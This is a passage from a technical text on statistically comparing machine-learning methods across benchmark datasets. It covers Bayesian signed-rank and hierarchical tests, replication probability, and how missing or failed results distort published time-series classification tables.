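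3. Give each difference a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions. On average, the artificial difference gets half as much weight as a real one. Each set of weights is a guess at how common such differences are among all the datasets that might have been in the table.
4. Average every pair of differences, including each difference with itself. Multiply the two weights and add the product to one of three totals, depending on whether the average is below the band, inside it or above it.
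5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and record how often each total is the largest.

If *zᵢ* is a difference, *wᵢ* its weight and *r* half the width of the band, the total in favour of A is

θ_A = Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼ* I(*zᵢ* + *zⱼ* > 2*r*)

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The other two totals have the same form.

The pairs connect this procedure to the Wilcoxon test. Seven differences form 28 pairs if each pair counts once and each difference is also paired with itself. The average is positive for 18 pairs and negative for 10, and these counts equal the rank totals in the Wilcoxon test on A and B. "Better" therefore means that A tends to have the higher combined score on two randomly chosen datasets. A method can be better in this sense and still lose on most single datasets, as A does.

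With a one-point band, the probability that A and B are practically equivalent is about 80%, and the probability that A is better is about 20%. The probability that B is better is zero, because all its wins are by exactly one point, which is within the band.

Benavoli and colleagues applied the test to five classifiers on 54 datasets, drawing 150,000 sets of weights for each pair of classifiers. The table below shows five of the ten pairs. J48 builds decision trees, and grafted J48 is a variant.

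| First and second method | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | < 0.001 | 0.0% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.463 | 22.8% | 0.4% | 76.8% |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.1% | 95.6% | 4.2% |
| AODE and J48 | 0.077 | 91.1% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| J48 and grafted J48 | < 0.001 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A large p-value can mean that two methods are nearly identical or that the data are too noisy to separate them, and the second and third rows show one case of each. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are probably interchangeable. Naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly are not, but it is unclear which is better. The difference in the last row is highly significant but too small to matter.

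For readers who need a verdict, Benavoli and colleagues suggest accepting any of the three conclusions whose probability exceeds 95%. This threshold follows if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as drawing none. If drawing no conclusion counts as a loss of 1, a conclusion with a probability of 95% has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20, which is also 1. Readers for whom a mistake is less serious can use a lower threshold.

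### ROCKET and InceptionTime

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used the Bayesian test to compare ROCKET and InceptionTime, two of the classifiers from their multi-comparison matrix, on the 108 UCR datasets. The test gave a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better, a 17.3% probability that the two are practically equivalent, and a 5.0% probability that InceptionTime is better. For the same scores, the matrix gives a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.15 and a mean lead for ROCKET of 0.4 points. The Bayesian probabilities seem to favour ROCKET clearly, while the figures in the matrix look more like a draw.

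Both results can be right, and they nearly agree on the direction of the difference. If we set equivalence aside, InceptionTime's share of the remaining probability is 5.0/82.7, or 6%. The one-sided Wilcoxon p-value in ROCKET's favour, which is half the two-sided value, is 8%. The figures are also close for naive Bayes and J48, where equivalence is almost ruled out. Half the p-value of 0.463 is 23%, and naive Bayes has a 22.8% probability of being better. So with a weak prior, the Bayesian test provides about as much evidence of direction as the Wilcoxon test, along with a separate probability that the difference is negligible. Neither a probability of 77.7% nor a p-value of 0.15 meets the usual standard for a firm conclusion.

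The 77.7% measures confidence that ROCKET has an edge, however slight. It isn't the chance that ROCKET will win on the next dataset, since ROCKET won on only 58 of the 108, or 54%. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 54 times in 100, and all biases were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it favours heads is about 79%, even though the chance of heads on the next toss is still close to even.

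The low probability of equivalence is compatible with a mean gap of 0.4 points, which would fall well inside a one-point band, because the test counts pairs of datasets rather than checking whether the mean lies in the band. Large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean while leaving few pairs inside the band. For example, two methods that each win by ten points on half of the datasets have a mean gap of zero, but they are far from equivalent because a user would gain a lot by choosing the right one for each dataset.

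Someone who must choose between the two classifiers with no other information has a mild reason to pick ROCKET, but there isn't yet enough evidence to claim that it is the more accurate method.

### Choosing the band and the prior

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues do not say how wide a band they used, which makes their 17.3% hard to interpret, because the width can matter a lot. If we leave out the artificial difference and weight the other seven equally, the invented table gives 49 ordered pairs. With a one-point band, 32 of them count as equivalent, 17 favour A and none favour B. With a half-point band, 16 count as equivalent, 17 favour A and 16 favour B.

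The invented table is an extreme case, because four of its seven differences lie exactly on the edge of the wider band. But any single band also assumes that points on different datasets are comparable. A one-point band treats improvements from 98% to 99% accuracy and from 50% to 51% as equally negligible, although the first halves the number of errors and the second reduces it by only 2%.

Defenders of the band can reply that a significance test also has one, with a width of zero, which nobody believes is right. Benavoli and colleagues consider one point reasonable for classification and accept that other fields may need a different value. A researcher could still tune the band after seeing the results, so it is safer to fix it in advance or report the probabilities for several widths.

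The prior matters less when there are many datasets. Benavoli and colleagues changed the prior's artificial difference from zero to an infinitely large win for one method, then for the other. Across their ten pairs, no probability changed by more than 3.4 percentage points. With 54 datasets, the artificial difference carries less than 1% of the weight on average.

With seven datasets, the artificial zero has almost 7% of the weight. Replacing it with a huge win for A in the invented table raises the probability that A is better from 20% to 37%, so the result for a table this small depends heavily on an assumption that most readers will never see.

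Bayesian probabilities also don't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues argue that corrections such as Holm's are hardly needed, because they guard against rejecting a true null hypothesis and the null hypothesis is hardly ever true. They rely on the band to limit false alarms. The band deals with trivial differences, but a reader who picks the highest probability from 276 pairs will still tend to pick one inflated by chance. A model that estimates all the methods together and pulls extreme estimates towards the rest would address this, but they mention such a model only as future work.

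### Using the variation within each dataset

The signed-rank tests, Bayesian or not, use one difference per dataset, so a five-point lead counts the same whether it was steady across 100 cross-validation results or swung between −20 and 30. Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which uses all the cross-validation results.

At the lowest level, the results on each dataset vary around that dataset's true difference. These results are correlated because the training sets overlap, and nobody can estimate the correlation without bias from the results. The model therefore sets it to the share of the data used for testing, which is 0.1 when the data is split into ten parts. At the next level, the true differences on the datasets vary around an overall average, following a Student distribution. This distribution allows more extreme values than a bell curve, so one unusual dataset has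 less influence. The analyst then uses the fitted model to predict the difference on a new dataset.

Fitting both levels together pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average more than it pulls precise ones. A ten-point lead would shrink considerably on a dataset with erratic results but stay near ten on one with consistent results.

The hierarchical model can lead to a different conclusion from the signed-rank version. The probability that AODE is better than J48 falls from 91% to 46%, and the probability that they are equivalent rises from 3% to 51%. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such disagreements to large variation in the cross-validation results. The two approaches broadly agree for most of the other pairs.

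They also used the lowest level alone to compare the five classifiers on one dataset at a time, for 540 comparisons in all. A conventional test found 199 significant differences. In 142 of these, the Bayesian analysis gave a probability above 95% that one classifier was better by more than a point, but in six it gave a probability above 95% that the two were equivalent. Of the 341 comparisons without a significant difference, it found the two classifiers equivalent in 74.

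The model takes about three minutes for 54 datasets, while the signed-rank version takes less than a second. A bigger obstacle is that the model requires the score from every split or repetition, and a published table with one score per cell doesn't include these. Authors would have to release them.

### Confidence curves and the chance of replication

A report can also emphasize the size of a difference without using a prior. A confidence interval gives a range of possible true differences that fit the data at a chosen level, usually 95%. A confidence curve shows the intervals for every level. Its horizontal axis shows possible true differences, and its height at each one is the p-value for the hypothesis that the true difference has that value. The curve peaks at the observed difference, and a narrow curve means a precise estimate.

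For the mean difference between A and B, a curve based on the t-test peaks at 1.4 points. The 50% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.5 and the 95% interval from −2.3 to 5.2. The curve's height at zero is 0.39, which is the p-value for no difference, so a t-test would not reject equality. But the curve has the same height at 2.9 points, so a true lead of 2.9 for A fits the scores as well as no lead, which the p-value alone doesn't show. The curve has the same weaknesses as the t-test, including sensitivity to the ten-point gap on D5.

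A significant difference between two classifiers may not be significant when the experiment is repeated on new datasets. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that wins on 29 of 44 datasets, for a p-value of 0.049. If its true chance of winning on a dataset is 29/44, a repeat of the study on 44 new datasets has only a 57% chance of reaching significance, which requires at least 29 wins. Berrar has also proposed confidence curves as an alternative to significance tests for classifiers.

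Even the 57% is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true chance of winning runs from 50.1% to 79.5%, so the probability of replication could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99%. Berrar calls an interval this wide useless in practice.

The same reasoning applies to the Wilcoxon test. For large tables, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a test statistic of 1.96. If a study gets this result and the true effect is as large as the observed one, half of repeated studies will give a statistic below 1.96. MultiROCKET's lead over H-InceptionTime has a p-value of 0.0149. If the true effect is again as large as the observed one, and the statistic varies across studies as much as the test assumes under the null hypothesis, the lead would be significant again about 68% of the time.

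Berrar checked the formulas with artificial data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. One study compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine on 20 datasets. A p-value of 0.0027 corresponded to a 96% replication rate, and the other studies gave similar figures. Berrar therefore recommends aiming for a p-value of about 0.003.

That threshold may be too lenient for claims about new datasets. Each repetition drew new cases for the same 20 kinds of dataset, so the results varied less than they would have with 20 new kinds. If the statistic varied as much as the Wilcoxon test assumes, a 95% chance of replication would require a p-value of about 0.0003.

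The first study may still have picked the right winner even if its result fails to replicate in this sense. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) uses a database of results from medicine, psychology, economics and other fields. It finds that a significant result implies a high probability that the observed effect has the right direction, although significance alone does not imply a high probability of replication.

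### Several measures of quality at once

All these methods assume one score per cell, but a user may care about accuracy, speed and model size. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, distinguish three difficulties. Two measures can rank classifiers differently on a single dataset. Even when both measures give the same ranking, it can reverse on another dataset. A different sample of datasets could also give a different overall ranking.

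Their solution builds on stochastic dominance, an idea from decision theory. With a single measure, one method dominates another if its expected value is at least as high for every way of valuing scores in which a higher score is worth more. In the invented table, A dominates C because, when each method's scores are sorted from highest to lowest, A's score is higher than C's at every position. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has the highest score in the table but its worst score is lower than A's.

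With several measures, a method is certain to be better on a dataset only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on one, so many pairs of methods can't be ordered. Jansen and colleagues therefore also use the sizes of differences on measures where those sizes are meaningful. For example, if nothing else changes, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a bigger improvement than one from 70% to 75%. They then compare the methods' expected values under every way of valuing results that is consistent with both the orderings and the sizes of differences. Each comparison reduces to a linear program, a standard optimization problem. They address the third difficulty with a permutation test, which reshuffles the results to see what chance alone could produce.

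Jansen and colleagues' approach doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of accuracy a second of computing time is worth, but it leaves some methods incomparable, so there may be no single winner. Arrow's theorem shows that any way of combining rankings must give up some desirable property, and theirs gives up the requirement that every pair of methods be ordered. That is reasonable for a researcher describing what the evidence supports, but a user who has to choose one method will still need to weigh accuracy against speed.

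### Adoption and the population of datasets

In 2023, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues wrote that Bayesian approaches did not appear to be widely used. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Benavoli and colleagues released free code in R and Python. Habit and publishing incentives are more plausible explanations. Berrar notes that some leading journals and conferences ask reviewers to check for a significance test. Authors also rarely have to justify the 0.05 threshold, but if they report three probabilities instead, they have to explain them and justify their choice of band and prior.

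A more fundamental objection, which also applies to the mean's margin of error, is that benchmark datasets are not a random sample. A probability for the "next dataset" therefore has no clear meaning, whether it comes from the signed-rank test or the hierarchical model. The replication probability has the same problem, because it refers to a second sample from the same source. Going back to p-values would not help, because they also require random sampling to support claims about new datasets.

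One can avoid the assumption by drawing conclusions about only the datasets in the table. Benavoli and colleagues describe an earlier Bayesian method, by Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand, that estimates the probability that one classifier is truly more accurate than another on more than half of those datasets. They consider it a shortcoming that the conclusion doesn't extend to other datasets, but it may be the strongest conclusion the scores can support when the datasets weren't sampled from a larger population.

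## How missing entries arise and distort published tables

The summaries and tests described so far need a score for every method on every dataset. Published tables often lack some of these scores, and a method can look better because it failed on a hard dataset. Suppose B runs out of memory on D7, the hardest dataset in the invented table. B's mean over the six datasets it finished is 75.3, while A averages 71.4 over all seven, so B appears to lead by 3.9 points. On the six datasets that both finished, A averages 76.7 and leads by 1.3 points.

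B's mean rose from 70.0 to 75.3 only because it no longer includes a score of 38. If a method averages *m* over *N* datasets and loses the one on which it would have scored *s*, its mean changes by

(*m* − *s*) / (*N* − 1)

For B, this is 32/6, or 5.3 points. In an archive of 128 datasets, losing an equally bad score would raise the average by only a quarter of a point. Average ranks can shift in the same way. B would have come last on D7, so the failure improves its average rank from 1.86 to 1.67.

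### Why cells are empty

Some entries are missing because a run needs more memory than the machine has or more time than the researcher can allow. Yue and colleagues spent 228 hours training TNC, a rival encoder, on 125 UCR datasets, but less than one hour training their own, TS2Vec. TNC averaged 1.8 hours per dataset, so a limit of one hour per dataset would have left gaps in its column but none in TS2Vec's.

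Other gaps come from restrictions on what a method accepts, such as TabPFNv2's limit of 10,000 training samples. Yue and colleagues compared methods on 125 of the 128 UCR datasets, leaving out the three DodgerLoop datasets because they contain series with missing measurements, which T-Loss, TS-TCC and TNC cannot handle. But this kind of restriction can depend on how the data is prepared. Ren, Luo and Song (2024), in *Rank Supervised Contrastive Learning for Time Series Classification*, replaced missing measurements with zeros and obtained scores for TS-TCC and TNC on all three datasets, leaving only T-Loss's cells empty.

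Researchers also save effort by copying scores from earlier papers, which leaves gaps wherever those papers lack results. Franceschi and colleagues reported T-Loss scores for 125 of the 128 UCR datasets but compared the method with others on four different subsets of the archive. The comparison with HIVE-COTE and other established classifiers covers only 85 datasets, because nobody had published reproducible results for those classifiers on the 43 newest ones. The comparison with ResNet covers 71, because its scores came from an older version of the archive and some datasets had since changed. They had neither code nor full results for two other unsupervised methods, TimeNet and RWS, so those comparisons cover 12 and 11 datasets respectively.

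Researchers can sometimes fill a table entry even when a method's code is missing. Yue and colleagues found no official code for LogTrans, a forecasting model, so they modified someone else's implementation. A poor score for LogTrans could therefore come from the reimplementation rather than the model.

### Why memory failures fall on particular datasets

During training, a graphics processor has to store many of a network's intermediate results until it has used them to update the network. The memory this takes depends on the data as well as the method.

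For time series, length matters most. Attention in a transformer compares every time step with every other, producing *L*² weights for a series of length *L*. Pieper, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Distilled Representation Learning for Time Series*, call this the "well-known quadratic bottleneck". At four bytes per weight, one set of weights takes 4 megabytes for a series of 1,000 steps. It takes 1.3 gigabytes for a series in EigenWorms, a UEA dataset of worm movements, where each series has 17,984 steps. A transformer with three layers, each with eight sets of weights, would need 31 gigabytes for a single EigenWorms series, more than the 24 gigabytes on the card that Yue and colleagues used. Some newer implementations compute the weights in blocks and never store them all at once, so a memory failure may be due to the software and not the method's design. A convolutional encoder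 avoids the problem because it combines only a few steps at a time, so its memory use grows in proportion to length.

Memory use can also grow with the number of training samples. A method that stores the similarity between every pair of *n* samples needs *n*² numbers. At eight bytes each, that is 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 samples and 80 gigabytes for 100,000.

In graph learning, entries are usually missing because the graph has too many nodes, and a program that finishes easily on a small graph can run out of memory on a large one. A network that trains on a whole graph at once keeps a vector for every node at every layer. With two million nodes and vectors of 256 numbers, this takes about 2 gigabytes per layer. If the method also stores a value for every pair of nodes, the memory for those values grows with the square of the number of nodes.

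Yue and colleagues report memory failures for StemGNN, a graph network that treats the variables in a time series as nodes. Their table covers 20 forecasting tasks, with five forecast lengths for each of four datasets. StemGNN has no result for the longest forecast on any dataset. A footnote explains that it ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte card even with a batch size of one, so a smaller batch was not an option. But the appendix shows that the failed runs used an input window of 800 steps, twice as long as the window for the next-longest forecasts, and StemGNN might have finished with a shorter one.

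These failures could easily have made StemGNN look better. Its mean squared error (lower is better) averages 0.977 over the 16 tasks it finished. Informer, a transformer designed to use less memory, finished all 20 and averages 1.154. On the 16 tasks both finished, Informer averages 1.015, so nearly four fifths of StemGNN's apparent lead arises because Informer's average includes four harder tasks. Yue and colleagues avoid this distortion by leaving StemGNN's average blank.

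### Missing at random and not at random

How much a missing result biases a comparison depends on why it is missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper, *Inference and Missing Data*.

In the simplest case, scores are *missing completely at random*, meaning that the chance that a cell is empty doesn't depend on any of the scores. This might happen if a results file were accidentally deleted. Suppose B were equally likely to lose any one of the seven datasets. Its mean over the other six could range from 66.5 (without D1) to 75.3 (without D7), but the average over the seven possibilities would be 70.0, the same as B's mean on the full table. The missing score would make B's mean less precise but wouldn't bias it in B's favour.

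Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on information that the researcher has. If *R* stands for the pattern of filled and empty cells, the condition is

P(*R* | observed scores, missing scores) = P(*R* | observed scores)

The observed information can also include facts about the datasets, such as series length. Many memory failures probably fit this description, since they depend on length and not directly on the accuracy the method would have reached. The name is misleading, because such gaps can still bias a simple mean. If long series are also harder to classify, a method that fails on them loses mostly low scores. The rest of the table can reveal this, since A's score of 40 on D7 shows that the dataset B is missing is hard.

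When scores are *missing not at random*, the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens if training fails on the datasets that suit a method least, or if authors leave out their worst results. Readers can't tell from the published scores alone how large the bias is, but they can sometimes tell its direction. If the TimeNet and RWS papers reported mainly their best results, the selection worked against T-Loss. T-Loss still matched or beat TimeNet on 11 of 12 datasets and RWS on 10 of 11, so this bias can't explain its success.

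Comparing methods only on datasets where both have results removes much of the distortion. If any one of B's results were missing from the invented table, comparing the mean of the rest with A's 71.4 could put B anywhere from 4.9 points behind to 3.9 ahead, depending on which result was missing. On the shared datasets, A's lead would always be between 0 and 1.8 points. Some bias can remain, however. If B fails on long series and would also have classified them badly, the shared datasets are the ones that suit B. Whether to count the failure against B is a separate question.

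### One empty cell in the UEA archive

The average ranks in the table by Yue and colleagues confirm that it covers only 29 of the 30 UEA datasets. Ranks are whole numbers or halves, even with ties, so a method's ranks must add up to a multiple of 0.5. T-Loss has an average rank of 3.121. Multiplying this by 29 gives 90.5, but multiplying it by 30 gives 93.6, which is too far from a multiple of 0.5 for rounding to explain.

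Readers can use this check on papers that don't say how many datasets they averaged over. Yue and colleagues give the number, and their appendix names the omitted dataset as InsectWingbeat. Of the six methods, only dynamic time warping (DTW) has no score on it. DTW compares two series after stretching or compressing their time axes to line them up. To classify a test series, it assigns the label of the most similar training series.

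The appendix's only explanation is that DTW's result "is not reported". Yue and colleagues copied DTW's scores from Franceschi and colleagues, who had taken them from the paper by Bagnall and colleagues that introduced the archive. The result seems to have been missing already when Franceschi and colleagues wrote their paper. They write that T-Loss matched or beat DTW on 69% of the UEA datasets, which fits 20 out of 29 but no whole number out of 30.

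Computing time is a plausible cause. InsectWingbeat contains tens of thousands of series, so DTW would require hundreds of millions of comparisons, and the time for each grows with the square of the series length. None of the three later papers discussed here confirms this explanation.

The following table gives mean accuracies calculated from the scores Yue and colleagues report. The last column excludes InsectWingbeat and also ERing, another dataset with suspicious scores.

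| Method | 29 common datasets | All 30 datasets | 28 datasets, without ERing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS2Vec | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| TS-TCC | 0.682 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| TNC | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| T-Loss | 0.675 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| DTW | 0.650 | – | 0.669 |
| TST | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.626 |

DTW's missing score on InsectWingbeat changes the order of two other methods. TS-TCC has a higher mean than TNC on the 29 common datasets, but TNC has the higher mean on all 30, because it scores 0.469 on InsectWingbeat and TS-TCC only 0.264. A reader comparing just these two would have no reason to drop the dataset. Restricting a table to common datasets therefore lets a third method affect a comparison of two, even when the summary is the mean.

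Later papers deal with the same cell differently. Pieper and colleagues leave DTW out and compare the other methods on all 30 datasets. Their means for the five methods whose results they copied match the middle column of the table.

Fraikin, Bennetot and Allassonnière (2023), in *T-Rep*, keep DTW and report a score of 0.1 for it on InsectWingbeat. They say they took DTW's scores from Yue and colleagues, who left that cell blank, and they don't explain where the 0.1 came from. InsectWingbeat has ten classes, so 0.1 is about what random guessing would achieve.

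Their table then uses two different denominators for DTW. Its mean accuracy is still 0.650, the figure for 29 datasets, although the heading refers to 30 and the 30 printed scores average 0.633. The table also lists the new method T-Rep's average percentage improvement in accuracy over each rival. For DTW this is 43.6%, which includes the 0.1 on InsectWingbeat and would be 37.2% without that dataset. The first inconsistency makes DTW look better and the second makes T-Rep look better, so carelessness seems a better explanation than bias.

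Ren and colleagues seem to have run DTW themselves, and they too have no score for it on InsectWingbeat. Their table also lacks scores for TNC on InsectWingbeat and PenDigits, although Yue and colleagues report both. Ren and colleagues don't explain the gaps. Their printed mean accuracies, 0.654 for DTW and 0.345 for TNC, equal the sum of the available scores divided by 30, so they counted every empty cell as zero.

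This also changes the comparison between DTW and a method called InfoTS. InfoTS leads by 0.669 to 0.654 in the printed means, but DTW leads by 0.677 to 0.676 on the 29 datasets for which both have scores. The two are practically level, and InfoTS's printed lead of 1.5 points comes entirely from the empty cell.

Averaging methods over different numbers of datasets sometimes makes little difference. Pieper and colleagues describe their UCR means as averages over 128 datasets, but the figures for T-Loss, TNC and TS-TCC are the 125-dataset means from the earlier paper. The average ranks confirm this, since T-Loss's 3.720 is possible with 125 datasets but not with 128. TS2Vec has results on all 128, and its mean is 0.830 over the 125 datasets and 0.829 over all 128. Even if T-Loss had scored zero on the three missing datasets, its mean would have fallen by less than 0.02. One missing dataset out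 of 30 can change a mean more than three out of 128, because it is a larger share of the total.

### A score of 0.133 on ERing

A wrong score can distort a table as much as a missing one, and both spread when researchers copy published results. ERing, a UEA dataset of hand gestures recorded by a ring-shaped sensor, has six classes, so random guessing should score about 0.167. In the table by Yue and colleagues, TS2Vec, TNC, TS-TCC and TST score between 0.852 and 0.904 on ERing, while T-Loss and DTW both score 0.133, which is below chance.

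The scores differ according to who ran the experiments. Yue and colleagues ran the four methods with high scores themselves and copied the other two columns from Franceschi and colleagues. DTW's 0.133 probably came from the original archive paper, where Franceschi and colleagues got DTW's UEA scores. Poor gesture recognition is unlikely to explain why two unrelated methods have the same below-chance accuracy. A fault in the data or labels of the archive's first release would explain it, but none of the later papers mentions one.

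When Ren and colleagues reran the two methods, T-Loss scored 0.838 on ERing and DTW scored 0.933. This supports the idea that the early scores were wrong, although the settings may also have differed.

These two cells have a large effect on the published comparison. TS2Vec leads T-Loss by 3.7 points over the 29 datasets, and ERing alone accounts for 69% of that lead and 41% of TS2Vec's lead over DTW. Without ERing, TS2Vec still has the highest mean, but T-Loss rises from fourth place to second and trails it by only 1.2 points. Yue and colleagues report a gain of 3.0 points over the best earlier method, which in their table is TS-TCC. If T-Loss had the later ERing score of 0.838, it would be the best earlier method and the gain would be 1.3 points.

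ERing is also why TS-TCC has a higher mean than T-Loss but a worse average rank. Without ERing, T-Loss is ahead on both. The suspicious score affects average ranks much less than means, because T-Loss would still have come fifth or sixth on ERing with 0.838.

Other papers have since copied the 0.133. Fraikin and colleagues used it for both T-Loss and DTW. It has an especially large effect on their average percentage improvement, because T-Rep's 0.943 on ERing is 609% higher. Averaged over 30 datasets, that difference contributes 20.3 percentage points of T-Rep's reported 33.6% improvement over T-Loss. Without ERing, the average improvement would be about 14%. Pieper and colleagues also copied the T-Loss score, which accounts for a third of their method's 8-point lead over T-Loss on the UEA archive.

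Even the comparison in the original T-Loss paper has the problem. Two of the 20 datasets on which T-Loss "matches or outperforms" DTW are ties, including ERing, where both methods score 0.133.

### Failed runs that look like scores

A table with no missing entries can still contain failures. To fit TST, a transformer, into memory, Yue and colleagues kept only one time step in every k from the longer series, where k is the series length divided by 1,000, rounded up. For EigenWorms, k is 18. TST's score on that dataset is 0.748, compared with 0.847 for TS2Vec. Yue and colleagues disclose the thinning in the appendix, but someone who reads only the table can't tell whether TST learns poorly from long series or had less data to learn from.

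A less visible problem is that Ren and colleagues report T-Loss scores close to random guessing on four datasets: 0.060 on CharacterTrajectories, 0.080 on JapaneseVowels, and 0.100 on both SpokenArabicDigits and InsectWingbeat. On the first three, Yue and colleagues report T-Loss scores of 0.993, 0.989 and 0.905. These four datasets are the ones in the UEA archive whose series vary in length, which T-Loss was designed to handle. Most likely, something went wrong when the shorter series were padded to a common length.

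If these cells had been empty, readers would have known to be careful. In the printed table, T-Loss averages 0.581 over the 30 datasets, and the new method, RankSCL, leads it by 13.4 points. On the other 26 datasets, T-Loss averages 0.657 and RankSCL leads by 3.3 points. Three quarters of the published lead therefore comes from four runs that probably failed.

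## What a failed run should count as

Researchers have to decide what to put in a failed run's cell. Suppose again that B runs out of memory on D7, where it would have scored 38. The table below applies the main rules to this case. The average ranks also take C into account.

| Rule | Summary | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Mean score | 71.4 | 70.0 | A |
| Average whatever exists | Mean score | 71.4 | 75.3 | B |
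| Common datasets only | Mean score | 76.7 | 75.3 | A |
| Failure counts as zero | Mean score | 71.4 | 64.6 | A |
| Failure counts as a baseline score of 35 | Mean score | 71.4 | 69.6 | A |
| No failure | Average rank | 1.57 | 1.86 | A |
| Common datasets only | Average rank | 1.67 | 1.67 | Tie |
| Failure counts as last place | Average rank | 1.57 | 1.86 | A |
| Average over all compatible rankings | Average rank | 1.62 | 1.71 | A |
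| Short rankings get less weight | Average rank | 1.62 | 1.67 | A |

Averaging the available scores is the only rule that puts B ahead, and it does so because B has no score on the hardest dataset. Counting the failure as zero lowers B's mean by 5.4 points, which is too harsh because even random guessing would probably score well above zero on D7. The remaining rules are more moderate and rest on different assumptions about what a missing score means.

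### Keeping only the common datasets

Comparing methods only on the datasets they all finished keeps the test the same for every method and avoids inventing scores for failed runs. It assumes that the methods would compare in much the same way on the excluded datasets, which is doubtful if those are mostly the largest ones.

In their 108-dataset comparison of time series classifiers, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues left out four UCR datasets only because some of the classifiers had no published results on them. These are HandOutlines, FordB and two sets of foetal heart recordings, NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1 and 2.

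At least three of these four datasets take a long time to process. *Rock the KASBA* (2024), a study of time series clustering, allowed each run seven days, and one method, soft-DBA, still failed to finish on 12 of 112 datasets, including FordB and both sets of heart recordings. So the rule seems to have removed large datasets here, though probably without much effect on the results. ROCKET led InceptionTime by 0.41 points on the 108 datasets, and InceptionTime would have to lead by an average of 11 points on the missing four to cancel that.

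The effect can be larger when datasets are dropped for every method because one method is too slow to run on them. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) leaves out 17 of 85 UCR datasets because DTW would have taken too long on them. The selection was made without looking at any results, which rules out cherry-picking, but the sample can still lean towards small datasets.

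Omissions also pass from one paper to the next. *Soft Contrastive Learning for Time Series* (2023) compares methods on 29 of the 30 UEA datasets because DTW has no reported score on InsectWingbeat, although the encoder it builds on runs on all 30. *Divide and Contrast* (2026) drops both InsectWingbeat and EigenWorms because several older methods had memory or runtime errors. It cites the TS2Vec paper by Yue and colleagues as a precedent and attributes the omissions there to problems such as memory limits and unstable training. Yue and colleagues instead gave missing measurements and the unreported DTW score as their reasons.

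Adding a method to a table can only shrink the set of datasets with results for every method. If each of 24 methods independently lacked results on 5% of the datasets, only 29% of the datasets would remain. In practice, many methods fail on the same large datasets, so fewer datasets are lost but the bias towards small ones is stronger.

One remedy is to compare each pair of methods on the datasets that both finished. A third method's failed runs then can't remove datasets from the comparison. But each comparison uses a different set of datasets, so A's lead over C may no longer equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and even comparisons of means can form a cycle.

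A researcher can also accept the restriction and narrow the claim. *A Causal DAG Prior for Synthetic Time-Series Classification Datasets* (2026) uses TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to classify time series. It keeps only the 75 UCR and UEA datasets with at most ten classes and at most 500 values per example. Its appendix lists the 83 excluded datasets and the limit each one exceeds, so readers can see that the results concern short series with few classes, which make up less than half of the two archives.

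### Counting a failure as last place

In *On the statistical evaluation of algorithmic's computational experimentation with infeasible solutions*, Carvalho (2019) objects that leaving out failures discards information about how an algorithm behaves. The paper is about optimization, where an algorithm fails if it finds no valid solution within the time limit. Carvalho ranks algorithms on each problem by the quality of their solutions and breaks ties by running time. An algorithm that fails ranks below every algorithm that succeeds and ties with any others that fail.

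Carvalho applied this scheme to three algorithms on 152 difficult problems. Their average ranks were 1.47, 1.99 and 2.47, and all three pairs differed significantly under the Nemenyi test. The scheme leaves no missing values, so it works with any test on ranks.

This rule is appealing because it assumes only that some answer is better than none. In the invented table it happens to give the right average ranks, because B would have come last on D7 anyway. If B had failed on D1, where it would have come first, its average rank would have worsened from 1.86 to 2.14.

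For classifiers, though, ranking a crash last is questionable, because a method that guesses labels at random would outrank one that crashed. A developer could avoid automatic last place by catching the crash and printing the same label for every test case. The penalty also depends on how many other methods are in the table. If it included six cut-down versions of A that all ran on D7, B's failure there would put it six places lower.

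When the score is a running time, researchers have other options. One common measure, PAR10, counts an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit. Carvalho objects that this creates many outliers. Another is the expected time to succeed if the user keeps restarting the program:

expected time = *T*(success) + [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × *T*(failure)

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the two *T* values are the average lengths of successful and failed attempts. If a program succeeds after 10 minutes half the time and fails after 60 minutes the other half, its expected time is 70 minutes. This makes sense for programs that fail by chance. A run that needs more memory than the machine has will fail every time, so its expected time is infinite.

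### Performance profiles

*Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (Dolan and Moré, 2002) proposed a way to include failures without choosing a penalty. Dolan and Moré objected that averaging running times over the problems that every program solved is biased against the most robust programs, since it ignores the problems that only they could solve. Assigning a time to each failure avoids this bias, but they considered the choice of time subjective.

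Their method divides each program's time on a problem by the best time any program achieved there. If *rᵢ* is this ratio on problem *i*, the program's performance profile is

ρ(τ) = (number of problems with *rᵢ* ≤ τ) / *N*

At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of problems on which the program was fastest. At τ = 4, it gives the share the program solved within four times the best time. A failed run never counts as solved, however large τ becomes, so the curve levels off at the program's success rate.

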